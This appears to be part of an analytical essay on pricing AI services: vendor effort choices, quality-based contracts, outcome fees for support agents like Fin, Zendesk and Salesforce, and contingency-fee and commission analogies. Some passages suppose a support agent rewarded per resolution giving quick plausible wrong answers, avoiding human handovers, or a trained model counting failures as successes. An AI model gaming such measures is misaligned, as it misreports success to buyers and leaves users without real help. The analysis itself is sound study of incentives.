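Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives other reasons for the change to medium effort. High effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results, was much faster on most tasks, and let subscribers do more before they reached their usage limits. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff". It says it never intentionally degrades its models, and blames some of the complaints on a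 bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning and on a 16 April instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

The details of the reversal fit both accounts. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94* reposts a note that restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, for users on cloud platforms and for people with API keys, who pay by the token. The note does not mention individual Pro and Max subscribers, for whom extra reasoning brings Anthropic no extra revenue. This omission suggests that Anthropic was limiting its costs. But the note also implies that customers who paid by the token had been on medium effort, which would have reduced Anthropic's income from them.

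A shortage of computing power would explain both. Nolan reports widespread speculation about such a shortage, although an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. A company short of chips has reason to economise on computing power, whatever its pricing.

The saving did not last. By late April the default was high effort or above for every user, and Anthropic (2026) launched Opus 4.8 in late May with high effort as its default. Claude Code's users were well placed to force the change because programmers can see when their code gets worse. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never find out that the model would have given a better answer if it had thought for longer.

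### When is extra effort worth the vendor's while?

A success fee gives the vendor a reason to spend more on a request only when that makes success more likely. Suppose extra reasoning on a support question costs the vendor 2 cents. Under token billing, it would bring in 3 cents whether or not it helped. Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor earns $0.99 only if it solves the problem. All the figures except the $0.99 are invented.

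| Price | Extra reasoning raises the chance of success from 60% to 65% | Extra reasoning raises it from 60% to 61% |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Vendor gains 1 cent | Vendor gains 1 cent |
| Subscription | Vendor loses 2 cents | Vendor loses 2 cents |
| Success fee | Vendor gains 2.95 cents on average | Vendor loses 1.01 cents on average |

A vendor paid by the token always does the extra reasoning, one paid by subscription never does, and one paid a success fee does it when it helps enough to justify its cost. This is the strongest argument for outcome-based pricing, because the vendor knows most about what its models can do and what they cost to run, and the fee gives it a reason to use that knowledge to solve the problem.

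The table doesn't account for customers leaving. A subscription business that always skimped would lose its subscribers, and a token seller that padded every answer would lose buyers to a more concise rival. Both have some reason to serve people well, but that reason is weak where people cannot judge quality.

A success fee can also be too small. If a shopper is owed a $120 refund, raising her chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth $1.20 to her. But it would cost the vendor 2 cents and add only 1 cent to its expected fee, so the vendor would not make the effort.

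### How a contract can pay for quality

A hidden switch to a cheaper model is hard to prove from the answers alone, so economists have looked for contracts that would make the switch unprofitable. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, imagine a healthcare company that wants the best available model to summarise its medical notes. At a fixed price per token, the vendor could send some of the notes to a cheaper model and put any poor summaries down to chance. Their contract works as follows:

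1. The buyer commits itself in advance to a payment for each score that an answer might receive.
2. The vendor, which knows the payments and its own costs, chooses a model.
3. The model writes the answer.
4. An automatic evaluator scores it. For code this might be a set of tests, and for a summary another language model.
5. The buyer pays the amount that goes with the score.

The buyer never learns which model the vendor chose, so the buyer has to set the payments to make the best model also the most profitable one for the vendor.

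For example, suppose a strong model costs the vendor 3 cents per answer and passes the evaluation 80% of the time, while a weak one costs 1 cent and passes 60% of the time. At a fixed 5 cents per answer, the vendor makes 2 cents with the strong model and 4 cents with the weak one, so it uses the weak one. Now let the buyer pay only for passes, at *t* cents each. The strong model brings in 0.8*t* − 3 on average and the weak one 0.6*t* − 1. The strong model is at least as profitable once *t* reaches 10 cents. (At exactly 10 cents the two are level, and the theory assumes that the vendor then does what the buyer prefers.)

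The buyer now pays an average of 8 cents per answer instead of 5. For the extra 3 cents, it gets a pass rate 20 percentage points higher, which is worth it if the buyer values a pass at more than 15 cents.

Saig and colleagues showed that designing such a contract amounts to designing a statistical test. Think of a pass as evidence that the vendor used the strong model. This evidence can mislead in two ways: the weak model passes 60% of the time, and the strong one fails 20% of the time. Call the sum of these error rates *R*, here 0.8. Let *b* be the most that the strong model could cost over and above the cheapest one, here 2 cents. They proved that the contract with the lowest maximum payment takes the test with the smallest *R* and pays

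*b* / (1 − *R*)

whenever the test points to the strong model. In the example that is 2 / 0.2, or 10 cents, as before. If there are several cheaper models, *R* is the error for whichever one is hardest to tell from the best. The buyer needs to know only *b*, and not the vendor's actual costs, which vendors rarely disclose.

The buyer must therefore pay more when the models perform more alike. If the weak model passed 75% of the time, *R* would be 0.95 and the payment 40 cents. Saig and colleagues found this when they calculated contracts for three sizes of CodeLlama, an open programming model. Of two sets of programming problems, the easier one required a higher payment because the small models did nearly as well on it as the large one.

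When an answer can only pass or fail, the best contract pays only for a pass, as a success fee does. Finer scores allow other payment schemes. For chat answers that GPT-4 marked from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and a bonus for the best. When the buyer didn't know the vendor's costs, the lowest possible average payment was about 15% higher. The chat models came from the Llama 2 family of 2023, so these amounts are long out of date, but the formula doesn't depend on them.

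### Inspecting only some of the answers

Evaluation costs money too, and can use up everything the buyer would gain. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, with dollars added here for clarity. Good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the vendor $1, while bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing. If the buyer can tell them apart only by inspecting the work, it must spend $1 on the inspection and $1 on the vendor. The buyer then gains nothing, even though good work is worth $1 more than it costs to do.

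The researchers' answer is to check a free signal first and pay for an inspection only when the inspection is likely to be informative. They tried this on data from AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 prompts with answers from many models. The vendor could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The paid inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the buyer.

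Under the best adaptive contract, the buyer inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison and nothing for one that loses. It pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. This makes GPT-4o the vendor's most profitable choice and leaves the buyer $1.00 better off per answer on average. That gain is 14% larger than under the best simpler contract, which pays by length alone.

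Paying little for long answers makes sense because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, tended to write more than GPT-4o. A long answer was therefore poor evidence that the vendor had used the best model.

All three models are now obsolete, so a buyer would have to recalculate these payments for current models, and again whenever the models changed. The contract also assumes that the vendor chooses only which model to use, not how it writes. A real vendor that knew the payment rule could instruct its model to write longer or shorter answers, and the contract's measure may then no longer reflect quality.

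Code is less exposed to that trick because the buyer can run it. In a second case, Saig and colleagues used data on 500 real software bugs and six OpenAI models, the best being GPT-5. The buyer ran two tests and then decided whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run the extra ones after two passes. When tests cost more, it was to run them only after two failures, and when they were very expensive, not to run them at all.

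Buyers could also save money by inspecting at random. In theory, a buyer can keep cutting its inspection costs by checking less often and promising larger payments when it does check. At the extreme, the vendor would work for a tiny chance of an enormous sum, which no real business would accept. The researchers therefore also studied limits on the buyer, such as a rule that an inspection can only lower the payment. Under these limits, random inspection still never costs the buyer more, and sometimes costs it less.

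### What the theory takes for granted

These contracts need a result that the buyer can measure and trace to the vendor's work. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply a standard rule from economics: a payment should depend most on whatever gives the clearest evidence of effort. In their version, a consulting firm can be paid for outcomes, such as higher sales, or for inputs, such as hours and computing. The best mix is

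weight on outcomes / weight on inputs = noise in the inputs / noise in the outcomes

where noise means the variance of each measurement. If the outcome is four times as noisy as the inputs, it should have a quarter of their weight. Noisy outcomes also make the vendor's income depend on luck, and the vendor will want a higher average payment in return. If both measurements are poor, a fixed fee may be best.

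AI agents can reduce some of this noise because they record what they do. A log can show exactly how many shoppers an agent spoke to and how many then bought something, but not how much credit the agent deserves for those sales. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that where outcomes have many causes, contracts that pay for both inputs and outcomes are likely to be permanent rather than a step toward pure outcome-based pricing.

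The theory also assumes that the buyer is the one who benefits from a good answer, as when a company pays to have its own software repaired. But in the case of the shopper with the split boots, the buyer is the shop. If the shop would rather she took the voucher, a contract that perfectly aligned the vendor with the shop would serve her worse than one that aligned them less closely.

Finally, the contracts work only if the vendor responds to money. The company that chooses the model need only prefer more profit to less, as most companies do, within the limits set by law, reputation and their own principles. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen extend this assumption to the AI agents themselves, which they think may absorb their makers' goals in training, but the contracts don't depend on that more speculative claim.

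Ordinary users are less certain to benefit from such contracts. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think outcome-based pricing could spread because buyers like it. But they expect that if a few developers come to dominate the market, only buyers with enough bargaining power will get it. So far, OpenAI has reportedly offered it to some major customers. Someone with a $20 subscription cannot negotiate terms and still depends on the default level of effort the company chooses.

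## What does a success fee reward when success is hard to measure?

Charging for results requires a way to tell success from failure. For code, the buyer can run tests. In customer support, where success fees are most established, the main evidence is what the user does after the last answer, and often the user does nothing. The user may have closed the chat because the problem was solved or because they gave up, so each vendor has to decide when to charge for a conversation that ends without a reply.

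### What Fin charges for

The $0.99 fee covers both hard and soft resolutions, termed "confirmed" and "assumed" in Fin's pricing rules. A user can confirm a resolution with a reply as brief as "Ok thanks", and a resolution is assumed if the user doesn't reply.

Intercom acknowledges that if a user is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, this counts as an assumed resolution and the buyer pays. But Fin is supposed to hand the conversation to a human when it detects frustration. The buyer pays nothing for that handoff, or if the user asks for a person, or if Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. If the user later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the fee, even in a later billing period.

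There are exceptions. Buyers can write procedures, which are sets of steps for Fin to follow. If a procedure ends by passing the user to an employee, the buyer pays $0.99, but the handover would be free if the same instruction were in the buyer's general escalation rules. Some buyers also have Fin collect details before an employee takes over. If a user asks for a person but stops replying when Fin requests these details, Intercom still counts a resolution and charges for it.

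If Fin wrongly told the shopper with the split boots that she was too late for a refund, the vendor's fee would depend on whether she persisted. The vendor would earn $0.99 if she gave up, but normally nothing if she typed "I want to talk to someone" and an employee took over.

### Ten times as much for a promising lead

Fin also works in sales, where it questions potential customers for the buyer's sales team. The vendor charges $9.99 if Fin judges that a potential customer meets the buyer's criteria and, for example, books them a sales call, and $0.99 if Fin judges that they don't. The vendor therefore earns $9 more when Fin accepts a doubtful candidate than when it rejects one.

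The buyer writes the criteria, and its salespeople would soon complain if the agent booked them hopeless calls. But a criterion such as "seriously interested" leaves room for judgement, and the fee doesn't depend on whether the prospect ever buys. HubSpot's sales agent has the same weakness, because HubSpot charges $1 for each lead the agent recommends, whether or not the lead becomes a customer, as The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out. There is no public evidence that either agent too readily accepts doubtful prospects.

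The definition of a sales success can also change quickly. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, buyers in August 2026 paid $9.99 even when Fin only sent a qualified prospect to sign up on their own. By November, Intercom offered a $0.99 rate for this outcome, but existing customers keep paying the full price until they change a setting.

### Slower answers, more resolutions

The company's own research provides the best evidence that the number of resolutions can rise without better answers. In late 2024, it ran an A/B test on live conversations to learn how waiting affected users, and it published the results the following April in *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025). The engineers had no easy way to make Fin faster, so they slowed it down in some conversations.

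| Added delay | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 5 seconds | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 3% |
| 15 seconds | 2% |
| 20 seconds | 1% |

The delays stayed within Fin's usual range, since about one conversation in a hundred already took at least 20 seconds longer than the typical one. The company received no complaints it could trace to the test.

The team expected the delays to drive people away, raising assumed resolutions and lowering confirmed ones. Assumed resolutions did rise, and mainly because of this, the share of conversations that counted as resolved, and that the company could charge for, rose by as much as 2 percentage points. But confirmed resolutions also rose, by about 0.4 points at the longer delays. Users were no more likely to answer "no" when Fin asked whether it had helped, and satisfaction ratings showed no clear change.

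These results were so surprising that the team ran two more tests. In one, they slowed down the company's older support bot, which is much faster than Fin because it doesn't use a language model. In the other, after an unrelated change had made Fin two seconds faster, they added the two seconds back for some users. Both gave similar results.

Tabacof's best explanation is that people value an answer more when it seems to have taken effort. Some users had complained that Fin's emails arrived suspiciously fast. When the company showed people detailed updates on what Fin was doing, confirmed resolutions fell slightly, perhaps because Fin seemed less human. The team then tested replacing the word "thinking" with a typing indicator, and mentioning "AI agent" less often on the screen. Tabacof reports promising early results, but adds that such changes must stay within legal and moral limits.

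The delays raised Fin's resolution rate by up to 2 points without improving its answers. That is as large as the lead Intercom later reported for Apex over GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor that cared only about fees could therefore gain about as much from adding a pause, which costs almost nothing, as from using a better model.

The experiment is weaker evidence of harm. Some of the people who left may have found the answer useful, while others may never have seen it. Tabacof notes that Fin can deliver an answer that nobody reads, and the buyer may still pay for it. The rise in confirmed resolutions suggests that some users were more satisfied. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded for resolutions.

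The company did not adopt the delays. By March 2025, the median wait before Fin began to answer had fallen to seven seconds, 60% below its peak. Tabacof explains that buyers might welcome a slightly higher resolution rate but would much prefer a good experience for their users. That preference let the company resist the incentive, but this was an easy case because buyers can see for themselves when an agent is slow.

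Even so, the resolution rate had already misled the team. The team's biggest speed improvement took several attempts because faster versions kept scoring worse, which the team at first blamed on the prompt. When a new version is faster, the company now adds a third test group that gets the new version slowed to the old speed. Without this third group, a company that relies on its resolution rate could mistakenly reject a better product.

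### How losing users can pay

Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 under rules like Fin's and compares two versions of its agent on 1,000 conversations each. Policy A hands over to a human fairly readily, while Policy B keeps trying for longer. The conversation counts are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the problem | 600 | 580 |
| User gives up silently | 100 | 170 |
| Agent hands over to a human | 300 | 250 |
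| Conversations the vendor charges for | 700 | 750 |
| Revenue | $693.00 | $742.50 |

Policy B solves fewer problems and loses 70 more people, but it earns $49.50 more. If the vendor chose by resolution rate, it would pick B, 75% to 70%.

The buyer might prefer B too, because it sends 50 fewer conversations to the buyer's staff. Intercom's chief executive has quoted $26 for a human resolution, and at that rate B saves $1,300. The cost of losing some of the 70 people as customers won't appear in the support budget.

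Now suppose a checker reviews silent conversations before the vendor charges for them. Let *c* be the share of silent failures that it catches, and assume that it never rejects a real solution. The vendor then charges for 600 + 100(1 − *c*) conversations under A and 580 + 170(1 − *c*) under B. A earns more only if

20 > 70(1 − *c*), or *c* > 5/7.

The checker must therefore catch more than about 71% of silent failures for the vendor to earn more under A than under B. If it catches half, the vendor charges for 650 conversations under A and 665 under B. A checker that also wrongly rejects 10% of the real solutions must catch more than 74% of the silent failures.

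Refunds to buyers help in the same way. Suppose 40% of the people who gave up return to the same conversation, and the checker catches half of the rest. The vendor then loses its fee for 70% of the silent failures. That is still just short of five sevenths, so B earns 99 cents more than A.

But people don't always return to the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's forum, evidueMaker (2026) asked how often users send an email or start a new chat after Fin has marked their problem as resolved. Fin's rules give no refund in such cases. Nobody in the discussion had measured the rate. evidueMaker had an interest in the answer, having considered building a product to audit these bills.

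One participant who audited Fin at a business with about 2,000 conversations a month typically found only a handful of false resolutions. In most of these, Fin had given a good answer that the user didn't follow or didn't like. But Wright (2026) reports in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* that "a lot" of the assumed resolutions at her company were not real, usually because the question was complex or personal. People with complaints are more likely to post on a forum, so these accounts show that false resolutions happen but not how common they are.

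### Can a language model tell who was helped?

When Zendesk began charging by resolution in August 2024, it waited for 72 hours of inactivity and had an AI system confirm that the bot's reply was relevant. That was a low bar, because a relevant answer can still be wrong. Zendesk later adopted a stricter test, described in its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which used a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent had resolved the request satisfactorily. For some chat agents, this assessment took place by default only two hours after the first message.

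Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted the conversations its AI agents handle into three tiers. If a human had to finish the job, the conversation is an "assisted escalation" and doesn't count against the buyer's allowance of resolutions. Otherwise, after 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model evaluates the text. If the model classifies the problem as solved by the agent, the conversation is a "verified resolution" and the buyer pays. If not, it is a "contained resolution" and is free. A verified resolution costs $1.50 for buyers who commit to a volume in advance and $2 for those who don't, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026).

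This check should protect users better than a rule that treats silence alone as success. Zendesk earns nothing from a conversation that ends with an obviously useless answer, so it has a reason to improve the answer. How much it helps users depends on how many silent failures the model catches, and Zendesk's description gives no error rate.

Even a very good model can judge only what is in the text. *The Pricing Conundrum* describes a hypothetical furniture shopper who decides that a return is more trouble than it's worth and gives up. The conversation looks the same as one with a satisfied shopper, because in both the agent gives a plausible answer and the shopper doesn't reply. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* examined 67 real conversations in which people asked an AI for shopping advice, and none showed whether the user had bought anything or given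 up. In 49, the user sent no relevant later message, and in the other 18, the user wrote again but didn't mention the outcome.

Companies with human support staff have the same difficulty. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) study "silent abandonment", in which customers waiting for a text reply leave without telling anyone, so the company can't be sure who is still there.

The model's instructions matter too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes the questions a language model answers when grading contact centre agents. The model must record a good experience if the customer was neutral and showed no sign of dissatisfaction, and one cue is "absence of complaints or pushback". That seems fair when the grade affects an employee, who should get the benefit of the doubt. But if a vendor used the same question to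 decide what to charge, that benefit would go to the vendor, and polite people who gave up would count as satisfied.

A transcript is even less reliable evidence of success when the agent takes actions. A participant in evidueMaker's discussion pointed out that a user may leave happy because Fin has promised a refund, even if the refund never goes through. The transcript would look like a success, and someone would have to compare it with the buyer's payment records to find the failure.

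### Who controls the checker?

Zendesk both collects the fee and runs the check. When it announced its newest plans in November 2026, it said that it "evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness". It can choose the model that runs the check, write the instructions and decide how certain the model must be. If a small change in the instructions turned 50 contained resolutions into verified ones, a buyer paying $2 per verified resolution would owe $100 more for the same service.

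Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* says a vendor has "an inherent conflict of interest" when it judges which conversations its own AI resolved. Fin competes with Zendesk and recommends its own quality score instead. But Fin's $0.99 fee doesn't depend on that score, because Fin can charge it when a customer simply doesn't reply to an answer. OpenAI would face the same conflict if it judged which support conversations its own AI had resolved.

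Since May 2026, Zendesk has shown buyers which tickets it counted as resolutions (Zendesk, 2026), and Fin's buyers can open every conversation they paid for. These checks should expose crude overcharging, but they are less useful for finding silent failures, because the transcript gives the buyer only the text the model had.

Zendesk also changed its headline measure of success that month, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). The automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions but now also includes contained ones. If an agent had 500 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, its rate would rise from 50% to 65% without any improvement in the agent. Zendesk warned buyers to expect a rise, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. But a manager who judges the agent by this rate will now count conversations that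 failed Zendesk's own check as successes.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its support agent, Help Agent, and uses fixed rules to decide what counts as a resolution. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* lists them. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the user's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also end either without a handover to a human or with explicitly positive feedback. If the user says nothing more, Salesforce counts a resolution when the session expires, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

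Martin asked whether a user who closed the tab and went to a competitor would count as a success. Prasad Raje, a senior Salesforce executive, replied that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Yet Salesforce Ben reported that Salesforce had promised buyers they would pay nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal rules, buyers avoid the charge only if the customer expresses dissatisfaction before leaving.

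One advantage of fixed rules over a model's judgement is that both sides can verify that the vendor followed them. In a dispute, Salesforce offers the full transcripts as proof. These settle whether it applied the rules correctly, but don't help a buyer who thinks the rules count the wrong thing. *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to get the definition in writing and warns that once money depends on a measure, people start to game it.

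Salesforce now sells resolutions under two sets of rules because it bought Fin. It completed the purchase on 10 September and puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76% (Salesforce, 2026). Both that rate and Fin's bills can include people who gave up.

### Hard cases and reluctant handovers

A flat fee is the same for a forgotten password as for a complicated billing dispute, which can cost the vendor far more to handle. Suppose an agent can respond to a difficult request in one of three ways. All the figures except the $0.99 fee are invented.

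| Response | Cost to the vendor | Chance of earning the fee | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate thoroughly | 30 cents | 25% | −5.25 cents |
| Hand over to a human at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give a quick, plausible answer that is wrong | 2 cents | 30%, if the user gives up silently | 27.7 cents |

The vendor loses money on a thorough investigation, so it has a reason to refuse hard cases. But it earns the most from a quick wrong answer, which gives it a reason to avoid handovers. An immediate handover would become more profitable than the quick answer only if a checker caught more than 93% of the silent failures.

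There is little evidence that vendors take only profitable cases. Intercom launched Fin at a price below its expected cost, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy, and says it wants Fin to handle more complex questions.

However, buyers do keep hard cases away from the agent, as human providers paid by results sometimes do. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a forum discussion started by bosbeest (2025), one participant described withholding Fin from their company's most important customers and from those whose requests it could never handle. Fin's rate of confirmed resolutions had by then reached close to 30%, partly because the company had also corrected its source material. The excluded customers probably benefited, since they could go straight to a person. But a vendor that excluded the same people to protect its margins could report the same improvement.

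In May 2025, bosbeest wrote in the same discussion that Fin's "Talk to Human" button appeared only some of the time, and Intercom's support team explained that the company was phasing it out. Users can still ask for a person in their own words, and there is no sign that Intercom did this to collect more fees. But without a button showing that human help is available, some users may not think to ask.

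Buyers can also find it hard to help users who stop replying. Wright wrote a rule telling Fin to pass these users to her company's staff. Fin then stopped answering even basic questions and sent everyone to the staff.

Zendesk's newest plan, Zendesk Unlimited, which is still in early access, removes much of the reason to avoid handing issues to a human. Tutova reports that buyers pay from $0.99 for each issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both", and no longer pay for each employee who uses the software.

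Suppose that rule applies to the two policies in the earlier example, and the buyer's staff solve every problem the agent hands over. Policy A then leads to 900 real solutions and policy B to 830. Without a checker, the vendor charges for all 1,000 conversations under either policy. With a checker that catches any silent failures, the vendor earns more under A. If the staff solve only nine in ten of the problems they receive, the checker has to catch just over 7% of the silent failures for the vendor to earn more under A, compared with 71% when only the agent's own resolutions count.

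The drawback is that the buyer pays Zendesk's fee even when the buyer's own employee does the work. Some buyers will find that unfair, although the fee replaces the old charge for each employee's access. Charging the fee either way should make the agent more likely to hand users over to a person.

### Who gets the credit?

When an employee helps solve a problem, the vendor and the buyer may disagree about who deserves the credit. bosbeest's company makes photo equipment for places such as museums and theme parks, where a fault quickly causes a long queue. When employees saw Fin give a stressed customer a wrong answer, they stepped in with the right one. Intercom counted these conversations as Fin's resolutions and charged for them because the customer had not yet asked for a person.

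According to bosbeest, Intercom explained that if buyers could avoid the fee by stepping in after the AI answers, a dishonest buyer could do so after every correct answer. So there is moral hazard on both sides, because the buyer can also deny the vendor credit for real successes.

But the rule also penalised honest buyers. During a server failure, many of bosbeest's customers wrote in at the same time. The staff already knew the cause and replied straight away, but each reply cost the company about a dollar. To avoid the fee, staff would have had to wait while customers worked through Fin's useless suggestions and asked for a human. An Intercom engineer suggested pausing Fin during failures. Another forum member suggested that Intercom waive the fee when employees step in, and investigate only buyers whose employees do so unusually often.

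On 21 May 2025, Intercom announced at a company event that it would no longer charge when an employee replied after Fin. It soon withdrew the statement and told bosbeest (2025) in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that it had described the billing incorrectly. Its November 2026 rules still allow the charge unless the user has asked for more help or Fin has said it doesn't know the answer.

bosbeest also checked how often Fin deserved the credit. Fin had taken part in 40 conversations over four weeks, and Intercom's software marked 16 of them as resolved by Fin. By bosbeest's count, Fin had not solved nine of the 16. That leaves seven real resolutions, or 17.5% of the conversations instead of 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which seems to be a slip.) The sample is tiny, and few businesses have staff who step in so often.

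Such mistakes could affect Apex's training as well as the bill. If the model that predicts resolutions during that training learned from records like bosbeest's, it may count some wrong answers as successes because an employee corrected them before the user could complain. It is not known whether Intercom removes such conversations from its training data.

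## What have contingency fees and commissions done to human professionals' advice?

Lawyers, estate agents and insurance sellers worked for success fees and commissions long before anyone paid for AI that way, and economists have measured some of the effects. This evidence is about people, so it applies to AI only by analogy. But many of these clients, like the users of a support agent, relied on advice they couldn't easily judge, from a provider whose income depended on the outcome.

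### A third of the award and all of the hours

American lawyers who represent injured people usually charge a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third, and nothing if the client loses. The lawyer and client both want a large award, but only the lawyer bears the cost of the hours it takes to win one.

Suppose a defendant offers $90,000 to settle. A trial would bring $150,000 on average and take another 200 hours of the lawyer's time, worth $150 an hour.

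| | Settle now | Go to trial (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Client's two-thirds | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawyer's third | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the lawyer's time | $0 | $30,000 |
| Lawyer's profit | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The client would gain $40,000 on average from a trial, and the lawyer would lose $10,000. More generally, let *T* be the average award at trial, *S* the settlement offer and *C* the cost of the lawyer's remaining time. A client who doesn't mind risk prefers a trial whenever *T* is larger than *S*. The lawyer prefers one only if

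(*T* − *S*) / 3 > *C*, or *T* − *S* > 3*C*.

So the lawyer wants to settle unless a trial would add at least three times what it costs. Here it would add $60,000, which is only twice the cost. Calandrillo and colleagues (2024) argue that contingency fees lead lawyers to make "quick kills" like this, against their clients' interests. But some clients, such as those with medical bills to pay, may prefer a certain $60,000 to a gamble on more.

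A lawyer can also save time by going to trial badly prepared. If 50 hours of work would bring an average award of $120,000, the lawyer would make $32,500 at trial and would turn down the settlement. The client would then get $80,000 on average, which is more than the settlement but $20,000 less than with proper preparation.

Hourly pay creates the opposite problems. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001) point out in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients* that a lawyer who earns the same whatever the outcome may bring a case that isn't worth bringing, spend too many hours on it and reject a settlement that the client should accept. Token billing rewards a vendor in much the same way. Polinsky and Rubinfeld propose keeping the contingency fee but having a third party cover part of the lawyer's costs, so that the lawyer's share of the costs equals the lawyer's share of the award. In the example,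 a lawyer who bore only a third of the $30,000 in costs would make $40,000 at trial and $30,000 from settling, and so would prefer a trial, which is also best for the client.

### Who gets a lawyer

Contingency fees let people sue even if they could never pay $30,000 in advance. They also give lawyers a reason to turn away weak cases, which a lawyer paid by the hour could profit from even if the client lost. For example, if a claim had a 5% chance of winning $200,000, a one-third fee would be worth about $3,300 on average, far less than the value of the time the lawyer would spend on it.

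In *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, Helland and Tabarrok (2003) used 1992 data to compare American states with different rules on contingency fees. They also compared medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited such fees. Both comparisons suggested that contingency fees improve the quality of the cases lawyers bring and shorten the time to settlement. States often limit these fees to discourage frivolous claims, but the limits may have led to more of them.

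A faster settlement could mean less waste or too little money for the client. Helland and colleagues' *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* found that 84% of cases from 2004 to 2013 settled, and that the average recovery was almost the same in settled and litigated cases. This offers some reassurance, because if lawyers routinely accepted far too little, one might expect recoveries to be lower in settled cases. But the cases that reach a judge differ from those that settle, so the similar averages don't rule out that many clients could have done better.

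In the same records, claims came disproportionately from poor neighbourhoods, which fits the argument that these fees widen access. Helland and Klerman (2024) note that personal injury lawyers often advertise on buses and in Spanish, apparently to reach poorer and Hispanic clients.

The filter also removes good claims that are small. Suppose a client is certain to win $15,000 but the case needs $9,000 of a lawyer's time. The claim is worth pursuing, but no lawyer will take it for a one-third contingency fee, which is only $5,000.

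Competition hasn't done much to lower contingency fees either. In the New York records, lawyers almost always took a third of the net recovery, the most the law allowed. *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland Stergar, 2026) finds that the percentage hardly varies over time, between kinds of case or with the lawyer's quality, and that lawyers don't pass on their savings to clients. Businesses that buy AI support can compare vendors more easily than an injured person can compare lawyers, so success fees for AI may fall faster as computing gets cheaper.

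### When estate agents sell their own homes

An estate agent who sells a client's house earns a commission on the price. Suppose the agent keeps 1.5% of the price after splitting a 6% commission with the buyer's agent and both their firms. If a $300,000 house could sell for 3.7% more by staying on the market longer, the owner would gain about $10,400 after commission and the agent about $167. The agent may well decide that the extra viewings aren't worth it and advise the owner to accept the first decent offer.

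When real estate agents sell their own homes, they keep the whole gain from a higher price. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared these sales with agents' sales for clients, using data on nearly 100,000 homes around Chicago. After adjustment for measured differences, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

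But agents may own nicer homes than their clients, or prepare them better for sale. *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) looked for such differences in the descriptions that agents write for property listings. Levitt and Syverson had used a list of 61 words and phrases from such descriptions. Liu, Nowak and Smith used a statistical procedure to pick about 600 for each city that helped to predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house. Mentions of small improvements, such as new paint and new appliances, were among the phrases that pointed to an agent's own home.

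Homes owned by real estate agents in Atlanta and Phoenix sold for 3% to 4% more than comparable homes before the analysis accounted for the text of the listings. After it did, the difference fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Much of the price gap that looked like harm to clients therefore seems to have come from differences between the houses.

A smaller effect may remain. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* found that sellers with an estate agent's licence got about 1.6%, or $3,200, more for their properties than other sellers. Sellers with a licensed spouse, sibling or parent got a similar premium. That could mean that agents try harder for people they care about, though relatives may also get free advice, such as what to repaint. A commission that rises with the price does reward the agent for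 getting the client more money, but the incentive is weak, and the evidence doesn't establish how much clients lose as a result.

### Commissions on life insurance

The damage is easier to see when two products serve the same purpose and the worse one pays the seller more. In India, an agent can sell term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies during the period of cover, or whole-life and endowment policies, which combine cover with savings and cost much more. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) shows that the combined policies were poor value.

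One popular endowment policy cost a 35-year-old man 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while term cover cost 2,767 rupees a year. If he bought the term cover and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, his family would have at least as much protection in every year. After 25 years, his savings would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy paid.

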